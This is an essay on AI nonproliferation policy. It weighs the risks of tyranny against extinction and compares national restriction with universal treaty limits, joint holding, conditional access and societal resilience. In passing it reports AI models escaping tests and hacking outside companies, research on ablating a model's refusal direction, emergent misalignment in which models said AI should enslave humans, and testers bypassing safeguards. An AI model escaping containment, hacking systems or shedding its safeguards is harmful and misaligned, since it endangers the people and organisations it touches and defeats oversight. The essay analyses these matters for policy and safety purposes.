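But a small dictatorship surrounded by stronger countries is easier to end than one that holds the only frontier systems. In 1979 Tanzania's army overthrew Idi Amin in neighbouring Uganda. A dictator with a monopoly on powerful AI would have no neighbour strong enough to do this. A policy that prevented several local tyrannies could therefore still be bad if it made a global tyranny much more likely.

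Defenders of restriction can also point out that rivals sometimes collude. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons, and two AI powers might work together to keep advanced AI from Brazil. A second holder would then do little for the excluded countries, but it would still restrain the first. The superpowers opposed each other in Berlin, Korea and Vietnam even while they cooperated against newcomers. A group of nations could instead hold a monopoly jointly, but this would restrain the nation hosting the computers only if that nation could not seize them.

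Domestic checks on a government that holds advanced AI may matter more than foreign rivals. Courts, journalists and officials who disobey are better able than any foreign power to protect American voters from a president who misuses AI. These checks had mixed results in the United States in 2026. Judge Lin ruled against the president, but not until six months after he acted. Protect Democracy learned that the seven-page framework existed but not what it required.

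Foreign threats can also weaken these checks. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation during the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges were reluctant to interfere with military purchases "during an active military conflict". Governments facing powerful rivals often make this argument, so allowing more nations to hold the systems could make courts at home more deferential. That is a reason to write the rules against AI-assisted coups before a crisis and to make them a condition of holding the systems.

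### Weighing tyranny against extinction

Unlike extinction, a tyranny might end. The Soviet Union lasted 74 years and Nazi Germany 12. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that totalitarian regimes are vulnerable when a leader dies and when their people can see better-run countries abroad. AI could remove the first weakness by carrying out a dead ruler's wishes. A worldwide monopoly could remove the second, because no independent country would be left for comparison.

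The difference between permanent and temporary tyranny should affect the calculation. Suppose a restriction lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point and raises the chance of tyranny by three points. Suppose also that a permanent tyranny is 80% as bad as extinction and a temporary one is 5% as bad. If a quarter of tyrannies would be permanent, the added risk of tyranny is as bad as 0.7 points of extinction risk, and the restriction is worthwhile. If half would be permanent, the added risk is as bad as 1.3 points, and the restriction does more harm than good. The restriction breaks even if about 38% of tyrannies would be permanent.

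Nobody can estimate that share with any precision, and the weights are just as uncertain. Someone who expects a permanent tyranny to torture people might consider it worse than extinction, while someone who thinks most people could still live decent lives under it would give it much less weight. The two dangers can also occur together. Plotters who used AI to seize a country would have to trust the AI with the army, and if they had misjudged it, they could lose control of both.

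The number of holders affects both the chance of a tyranny and how long it would last. Two or three independent holders might each become tyrannical, but any that stayed free could help the others' citizens or at least give them somewhere to flee. With a single holder, only that country's own institutions could prevent or end a tyranny. Justifying a monopoly would therefore require a much larger reduction in extinction risk than justifying a restriction that left several holders.

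## Effects on safety research

A nation that keeps frontier systems to itself must still control them, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that control. Researchers in many countries are working on this problem, so some critics object that restriction would slow safety research. Outside researchers might lose access to frontier models, and AI companies might have to shut out their foreign staff. Foreign safety institutes might be unable to test the models their countries must defend against, and scientists in rival countries might stop talking to each other.

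### Researchers outside the companies

How much outside researchers would lose depends on the access their research needs. Studying a model's behavior usually requires only access to a hosted model. Studying its inner workings (interpretability) requires the weights, which the leading American companies rarely share with universities. Interpretability researchers in both São Paulo and Chicago therefore work mostly on open-weight models, so barring Brazil from closed American models would do little harm to this kind of research.

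Open-weight models are good enough for some important safety research. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models, some of them Chinese, and found that a single pattern of internal activity largely determines whether a model refuses a request. Removing the pattern made models answer harmful questions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The result helps explain why people can strip the safeguards from such models so easily.

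In a 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models then gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, such as that AI should enslave humans. The effect was stronger in GPT-4o, which the team trained through OpenAI's hosted service, than in the open-weight models they tried. Some of the team worked in Britain and Poland, so a ban on foreign users could have kept them from using the model in which the problem was easiest to see.

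Two studies can't show how much of the field depends on open-weight models, but researchers who have to rely on those models are studying older abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If a dangerous behaviour appears only in the strongest systems, outsiders without hosted access may not see it for months.

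Limits on chips could do more damage to outside research than a ban on closed models. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 to 2.8 terabytes, so a university would need 18 to 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load them. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, controls that stopped Chinese firms from training them would also deprive American universities of research material.

### Foreign staff

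The June 2026 directive applied even to foreigners employed by Anthropic, including some who, Froman notes, maintained the models it covered. For 18 days, an engineer from London could not legally test a model she had helped build.

Eighteen days is too short to do lasting harm, but a permanent rule could do a lot of damage. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied the backgrounds of researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The count covers every kind of AI research, and some of the foreign graduates have since become American citizens. Even so, a company that had to exclude all foreign nationals would probably lose many of the people who understand its models best.

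Excluding foreign nationals would also have a security benefit, since a hostile government can put pressure on an employee whose family lives in its country. But nationality is a crude test of loyalty. A company that vetted its staff individually could keep a trusted British engineer and dismiss an American who was selling secrets.

### Foreign safety institutes

Britain set up the AI Security Institute in 2023 to test advanced models, before their release if possible. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. The institute cannot legally demand a model, so it depends on developers' goodwill. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies.

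Tests before and after release can find the same flaws, but early access lets the developer change the model before customers have it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes how government researchers received Anthropic's systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information. The researchers tried to get past early versions of the safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response.

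The June directive did little harm to the British tests, because the institute had already examined both models. A minister confirmed this in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the official record of a House of Lords debate on 16 June, but did not say whether the institute could still use the models after Anthropic switched them off. Another speaker said the institute had found ways around the safeguards before launch, including one that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. If so, the institute had access to the model but no power to delay its release.

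A more serious interruption began on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, though similar American organisations had access. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The official reason, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners got the models.

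That is a sensible reason for a short delay, and British users were not yet exposed to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had released it only to selected American organisations. The US government also soon dropped the request, according to an 11 October report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 1 December the institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It had built a realistic company network without deliberately planting a way to break in, and both models broke in. The institute ran these tests with the models' safeguards against hacking switched off, which an ordinary customer could not have done, so it evidently has deep access to OpenAI's models again.

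A foreign tester can also correct a developer's view of its own product. Anthropic acknowledged alignment problems in the summer's break-ins only after the institute published its findings. The company may have reached the same conclusion on its own, but the timing suggests the British work helped.

### Scientists in rival countries

American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). In AI safety papers, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner and has kept that position. The count includes a paper once for each foreign country among its authors and leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. In the same count, most American safety papers have no foreign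 author, so ending joint work with China would directly affect only a small part of American output.

The loss would be larger if Chinese researchers were doing important work that Americans stopped hearing about. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory used software to pick out about 30,000 papers on AI safety published from 2017 to 2022. About 40% had an author at an American institution and 12% had one at a Chinese institution. These figures are based on a broad definition of safety and predate most of today's frontier models.

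Chinese safety work has grown since then. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, counted about 26 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety from Chinese groups in the year to May 2025, more than twice as many as the year before, though the count doesn't measure the papers' quality. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and American models for dangers such as hacking, help with biological weapons and self-replication. At the end of 2024, 17 Chinese companies had also signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by a government think tank, but these are weaker evidence of safety work than published tests.

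Most of this research would continue under a restriction, using Chinese models. But each side might take longer to learn about failures the other had already found. Hatz's review of nuclear lessons for AI includes a warning from the researchers Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe that secrecy can worsen an organisation's own decisions and damage the trust it needs to cooperate with others.

### What a longer lead could pay for

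Defenders of restriction can reply that the most urgent safety work happens inside the leading companies. For example, only Anthropic could search the records of its past test runs for signs of a break-in, and only OpenAI can change how it trains its next model. A longer lead could give these companies more time and money for such work, if they chose to use the lead that way.

A leader in AI development would have to start safety research early. Hatz explains that if leaks kept rivals as close behind as Toby Ord expects, a leader that put off this research until powerful AI was nearly ready would have little time for it.

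Some safety methods also raise capability, so sharing them could shorten the lead. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers people prefer. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, although GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters. A rival that copied the method to make its model better behaved would also get a much better product.

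Scientific exchange in general has had the same mixed effect. Microsoft opened a research centre in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there invented deep residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. Bucknall and colleagues credit ventures like this with helping both the Chinese technology industry and AI worldwide. Someone who wants AI to advance more slowly might see that as a drawback.

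Suppose, for illustration, that the leading companies do 70% of the useful safety research and everyone else does 30%. If restriction halved the outside work, the companies would have to do about 21% more to make up for it. If outsiders did only 10% to begin with, the increase would be about 6%. But extra work inside a company is a poor substitute for an outside check.

Neither the co-authorship counts nor the British dispute shows which effect is larger. Researchers could compare the serious flaws users found after release in models that a foreign institute had tested beforehand with those found in models that none had. Mythos 5.1 would be in the second group, along with few others. Researchers could also compare interpretability research, which needs model weights, with research that needs only hosted access, before and after a change in the rules. Testing the argument for a longer lead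 would require companies to publish how much compute and staff time they devote to safety. If those amounts rose when rivals fell behind and dropped when rivals caught up, the defenders of restriction would have a good case.

### Locks for a rival's weapons

A government could also withhold capabilities but share the methods that make them safe. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) suggested before talks in September that sharing AI research might help the two governments keep AI under human control. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined the nuclear precedents to determine when the United States helped its rivals secure their nuclear weapons and materials.

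Sharing safety technology worked best when the technology was simple. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Americans were safer if a rogue Soviet officer could not start a war, and engineers could explain the early locks without revealing how American warheads worked.

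Securing Russia's nuclear material after the Soviet collapse was more complicated, because engineers had to install equipment at secret sites. The directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories exchanged visits in 1992, and their scientists began a joint programme in 1994. They improved security at many sites over the next two decades. Russia ended most of the work after relations collapsed over Ukraine.

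China asked the United States for help with warhead locks in the 1990s, and the United States refused. By then the locks were more sophisticated and built deeper into the warheads, so explaining them could have revealed details of the weapons. American and Chinese laboratories did begin to work together on protecting nuclear material, but this work stopped in 1999, when a congressional report accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

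Ding explains this pattern by arguing that rivals can share a simple technology even if they distrust each other, but sharing a complex one requires close cooperation in which each side may expose its secrets. The explanation fits the cases well, but there are only a few, and bad relations could have ended the work with Russia and China however complex the technology was.

Companies can share some AI safety methods without helping a rival train a better model. For example, a company can describe how its model escaped from a test, or how it noticed the escape. Sharing the details of a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons is riskier, because the examples used to train it show which questions are dangerous.

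Making a rival's AI safer could also encourage the rival to use it sooner. In a model by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz summarises, investment in safety can raise the total risk if it leads developers to deploy immature systems faster. This is less of a problem with locks on warheads, because warheads are not sold to the public.

### What rivals can safely share

Bucknall and co-authors look for research that rivals could do together at acceptable risk. They ask whether the work would advance dangerous AI in general, help the rival more than the leader, reveal other secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm. They think verification and shared protocols are easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations.

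| Area | Example | Main danger | Way to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much compute a training run used | A partner learns about secret hardware or hides a flaw that lets it cheat | Develop the tools in public and pay people who find flaws |
| Protocols | Common rules for reporting accidents | A country shapes the rules to favour its own firms | Keep to methods that both sides already know |
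| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner uses the chips to build stronger AI | Share testing software instead |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can hack | A partner learns how to get better performance from its own models | Test less sensitive behaviour, such as bias |

Arms control offers good precedents for verification. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped the two governments agree on how to check a limit on tests. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries allowed foreign aircraft to photograph their territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. AI inspectors could accept similar limits, for example by confirming how much compute a training run used without seeing the model.

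The classification is a matter of judgement, and the paper does not measure the benefits of cooperation. None of its 22 authors worked at a Chinese institution, so it is more reliable on Western concerns than on what the Chinese government would accept. The options it rates safest also leave out some of the most valuable work. Tests for bias are easy to share, but tests of a model's ability to hack or make pathogens, which matter most for catastrophic risk, could give a rival sensitive information and a target to train towards.

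Common rules for reporting accidents would be easier to agree on and would still be useful. OpenAI learned of its models' second breakout because the victim, an American company, announced it publicly. If the models had broken into a Chinese company instead, it might not have known whom to tell, or might have mistaken the intrusion for an attack by the US government.

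## Alternatives to dividing nations into holders and non-holders

Premise 4 holds only if no milder or fairer measure works as well as restriction. Common rules for reporting accidents would exclude no nation, but they would leave most of the danger in place, so a fair test compares restriction with more ambitious alternatives. Governments could limit AI in every country, hold the strongest systems jointly, supply AI to any nation that follows safety rules, or strengthen society's defences and let the technology spread.

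### The same limits for everyone

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed plan for restricting every nation. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, which they think could take decades. Their main concern is loss of control, but a halt would also keep stronger AI away from terrorists and slow the race between the great powers.

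The draft limits how much calculation a developer may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft uses the amount of calculation as a rough measure of danger. The last column shows how long a training run would take on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

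| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than two years |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the maximum. People could keep running models that already exist, but developers could not train them much further. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

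Checking compliance starts with finding the chips. Each country would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. Governments would search for undeclared chips using sales records, electricity data and informants. Scher and colleagues expect data centers with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to locate, but groups of fewer than 100 could be difficult to find. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data center.

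They would then have to establish what the chips were doing. They could measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of an operator's declared work to see whether the results matched. With the methods of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running one does, so a data center with slow connections could answer customers' questions but not train a new model.

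If one country suspected another of hiding a site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspect would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the treaty's executive council would have to approve each inspection unanimously. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by leaving both countries free to use their own satellites and spies, and by promising asylum to whistleblowers.

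Limits on chips would not be enough, because training methods keep improving. At the rate of improvement Scher and colleagues assume, a run that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take only 10^22 FLOP a little over four years from now. Anyone with 16 chips could then complete the run in a week without telling anybody.

The draft therefore also bans research into better ways of training general-purpose AI and into more efficient AI chips, as well as teaching or publishing the most dangerous of this work. It acknowledges that restricting research is normally a bad idea. To enforce the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in organisations that once developed AI. The leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, so governments might be able to track many of them. But a few people with a new idea might need only ordinary computers, and inspectors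 would have no reason to visit them.

The plan also depends on stopping before models become dangerous to use. It was based on the view, as of August 2025, that existing models could do little to help create superintelligence. American companies now use AI for much of their research, so inspectors might also have to check what people ask existing models to do. Scher and colleagues warn that this monitoring gets harder as models improve and might become impossible.

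### Countries outside the treaty

Countries that did not join could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them without special permission. The treaty would also control sales to them of other advanced chips, which it defines to include those in most phones. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though members could stop that too.

Members would refuse to sell to outsiders because outsiders would have promised nothing and admitted no inspectors. If an outsider built a superintelligence that nobody could control, the members' restraint would have been useless. Refusing to sell would also give countries a reason to join. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could start with sanctions and visa bans, then escalate to sabotage, seizures and, as a last resort, air strikes.

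This brings back some of the inequality that a universal rule was supposed to avoid. It is milder than in the NPT, because any country could join and then buy chips under the same inspections as other members. But members would still be unequal, because the United States and China could together amend the treaty for everyone. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, while Brazil would have no say over training runs in California.

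Scher and colleagues defend the small council because it could act quickly and because the treaty would fail without the two leading powers. These are good reasons to give both powers a veto, but not to deny everyone else a vote on amendments. The draft allows the council to add members, so the council could become fairer without changing the limits.

### When the limits should end

A universal limit also needs a way to end, or it could deprive everyone of the benefits of AI long after the danger had passed. Finke recommends a fixed term of five years. The conditions for raising the limit would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If governments could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it lapse.

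Good conditions for raising the limit are hard to write. Governments could raise it after several years without a serious AI accident, but somebody who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident on purpose. A clean record with weaker models would also be poor evidence that stronger ones were safe. Governments could instead require that expert attackers fail to get past a model's safeguards. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours in total without any of them defeating it on all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated it on all ten within five days.

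Finke would also let a country withdraw with four months' notice, because an outsider might acquire enough chips to catch up and members would need time to respond. But a member could use the same clause to resume racing. A leading country would already have the data centers, so it could begin a huge training run as soon as the four months ended. The paper assumes that members could not switch off one another's chips, in which case a country's main reason to stay would be its reputation.

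### Holding AI jointly

Governments could instead build the most powerful systems together. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares this option with nonproliferation and with limits that inspectors can verify.

They think nonproliferation is the easiest of the three to set up, since suppliers can begin without the consent of the countries they refuse to supply. Cheating also matters less, because the tenth country to get a powerful weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first. But nonproliferation leaves the holders free to race. If each new generation of AI gives them another reason to take risks, keeping the number of holders small only postpones disaster.

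Verified limits would restrain the holders too, but Emery‑Xu and colleagues found no clear case of great powers giving up developing a powerful weapon that had no substitute. When governments banned biological weapons in 1972, the great powers already had nuclear weapons as a substitute. The ban had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. The United States signed a treaty limiting missile defences the same year, but left it in 2002, after the technology had begun to look workable.

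Scher and colleagues cite more encouraging precedents, such as the 1991 START treaty, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to remove thousands of warheads and admit inspectors. It is a good precedent for counting and inspecting, but it left each side with up to 6,000 deployed warheads. A halt to AI would require both countries to forgo something neither has yet and each fears the other will build in secret.

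A cap might even make cheating more tempting. If it held the United States and China at the same level, a small secret project could put either ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the danger was likewise greatest when the two best teams were close together.

Under an international monopoly, one organisation would control the supply of advanced chips and develop the strongest AI on behalf of its members. The idea goes back to the report behind the Baruch Plan. Inspection would be easier than under a treaty like Scher's, because inspectors would only need to find large groups of chips outside the organisation, without working out what each was doing. With no national competitors, the organisation could also take as long as it liked to work on safety.

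This would address loss of control better than misuse, because older open-weight models would remain in circulation. It would work best if AI development had such large economies of scale that nobody outside the organisation could catch up. Evidence from 2026 suggests the economies of scale are not that large, since several American companies are at the frontier and Chinese developers are only months behind.

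The main objection is that whoever captured the organisation would have power nobody else could match. The country that hosted its computers might seize them, or a group of members might exclude the rest. Emery‑Xu and colleagues discuss two protections. Training could require digital keys from several governments, so that no country could start it alone, or the organisation could put its data centers where any great power could destroy them. Neither would help much if the host had already copied the weights.

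A joint project could also lose control of its system, and no other developer would have a system strong enough to help contain it. Emery‑Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too early to tell which of their options is most feasible. Of the three, the monopoly would require the most from the United States, which would have to share its lead with China and then trust an organisation it did not control.

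### Access in return for safety rules

A less demanding bargain would let any nation have advanced AI if it followed agreed safety rules. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed one in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of safe AI with other countries. They would also control chip exports so that countries outside the arrangement could not undercut it. The name comes from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology.

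*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes that an international organisation certify countries instead of individual companies. To pass, a country would need laws that met common safety standards and a regulator that enforced them. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified countries and could refuse imports that relied on AI from those countries.

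Aviation already works in a similar way. In 2021 the US aviation authority found that Mexico's regulator did not meet international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the regulator met them in 2023. The penalty was large enough to matter, and Mexico knew how to end it.

Conditional access addresses carelessness, whether it leads to misuse or loss of control, because it gives countries an incentive to be more careful. But it may reduce risk less than exclusion would. In the earlier example of a careless copier, excluding the copier cut the total risk to 10%, while raising it to the leader's safety standard cut the risk only to 19%. However, the leader caused most of the remaining risk, and the same conditions could apply to the leader too. If those conditions halved each developer's risk to 5%, the total would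 fall to just under 10% without excluding anyone.

For this to work, inspectors must be able to check the standards, and countries must value access enough to change their behaviour to keep it. Emery‑Xu and colleagues think such arrangements could do a lot to govern civilian AI, but doubt they could govern military AI. A government that thinks its survival depends on a secret weapon will not give it up to keep its export markets.

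The larger difficulty is that a supplier has to be able to withdraw access, or countries could ignore the conditions, but it could then also withdraw access for reasons unrelated to safety. Customers have to trust the supplier when models are hosted, as the June shutdown showed, whereas a supplier of chips has to trust its customers.

Chips that needed regular authorisation to keep working would shift power back to the supplier. An independent body could instead issue the authorisations and refuse them only on published grounds, which would also satisfy one of the conditions for a fair restriction. The United States would then have to let outsiders overrule it on the use of American products, a large concession but a smaller one than the halt or the monopoly would require.

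### Stronger defences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject attempts to control who has AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that nonproliferation is close to unenforceable because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, training gets cheaper every year, and criminals can ignore licences.

They also think nonproliferation makes society brittle. If only a few companies may build powerful models, thousands of businesses will depend on each model, and a single flaw in it could expose them all. A society that relies on keeping a dangerous model secret may also be unprepared when it leaks.

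Their alternative is resilience, which means making attacks less likely to succeed and limiting the damage from those that do. They would put most defences outside the model. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to determine whether a shop or a fraudster will send it, but an email provider can scan messages from many senders and block the suspicious ones. Defences against biological attacks include checking orders for synthetic DNA and testing sewage for new diseases.

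Suppose restriction would keep half of all would-be attackers from getting a tool, and better defences would stop half of all attacks. Either measure would halve the number of successful attacks, and both together would cut it to a quarter. But restriction would stop helping once an open-weight model could do the same job, while the defences would still work against attackers who used that model. Better defences also wouldn't require denying the tool to countries like Brazil.

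The autumn 2026 attacks support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because the attackers relied mostly on downloadable models and good security practice could largely have prevented the attacks. But calling restrictions "unenforceable" goes too far, because chip controls seem to delay developers who want to train their own models.

The two scientists returned to the subject with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They now describe AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research but do not assume this would lead to superintelligence. They still expect people and organisations to determine how fast AI changes society, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against its risks.

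That expectation creates a problem for their remedy. If organisations are slow to change, hospitals and water companies will be slow to improve their defences, while criminals can adopt a new tool without anyone's approval. The autumn's rise in attacks began only about two months after the release of ARTEX. The essay also describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A hacker learns within seconds whether a break-in has worked, so hacking is probably one of the tasks AI will improve at fastest.

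Scher and colleagues make the more basic objection that some attacks may have no adequate defence. They give biological weapons as a possible example, and think superintelligence could invent entirely new ones. Even if defenders could eventually secure every computer network, AI might be able to attack some before anyone had used AI to repair them. They consider it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against.

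Nobody can test that prediction, but biology gives some reason to take it seriously. Scientists produced the first Covid-19 vaccines remarkably quickly, yet the first approval in a Western country still came about 11 months after the virus's genome was published. The Omicron variant became dominant in the United States about a month after scientists first reported it. A vaccine developed at that pace would come far too late against a virus that spread as fast as Omicron and killed a large share of the people it infected. Good masks would help sooner, because they work against any airborne virus, but governments would need to stockpile hundreds of millions of them in advance.

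If some attacks cannot be stopped, that supports a universal limit more than an unequal one. An unequal restriction would leave the dangerous model with several holders, any of which could lose it to thieves, and other developers could eventually build their own. Only a limit that stopped everyone from building it would remove the danger. An unequal restriction works best when a defence is possible but needs another year or two.

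### What governments have agreed so far

The governments that would have to set up any of these arrangements have only begun to talk. When President Xi visited the White House on 24 September 2026, he and President Trump agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. According to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). This name covers all AI, not just systems smarter than humans.

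According to the Chinese account, the two countries could work together to prevent misuse, and AI must stay under human control. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that the arrangements include no enforcement or verification and would not slow either country down. She regards them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make a misunderstanding less likely to turn into a conflict. They are still useful because the channel would give both governments an agreed way to explain an accident like the summer's break-ins.

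Five days after the summit, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and afterwards.
2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works.
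3. An outside auditor checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal duties. It doesn't limit what the companies may build or how fast, although their leaders had called for a slowdown earlier that month. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes Dario Amodei calling it only "a start". Basu also notes that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Even a company with all four layers can ignore the problems they reveal.

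After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than a 2024 agreement between the two countries, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But neither government explained how the new agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The promise could mean very little, because an officer who approves an AI's list of targets in ten seconds counts as involved.

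Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows that the two presidents still disagreed about global rules. Xi had also called for safeguards in September. Such calls are easy for the country that is behind to make, because a shared limit would restrict the leader more. The United States tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in the same week as the Shenzhen talks.

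Scher and colleagues did not expect governments to adopt their treaty all at once. They suggest starting with measures that build confidence and make each country's AI projects more visible to the other. The incident channel is a confidence-building measure. Making the projects more visible would require both governments to reveal where their largest data centers are and what they are used for. The September agreement does not commit them to do this, and Bessent mentioned no such commitment in his account of Shenzhen.
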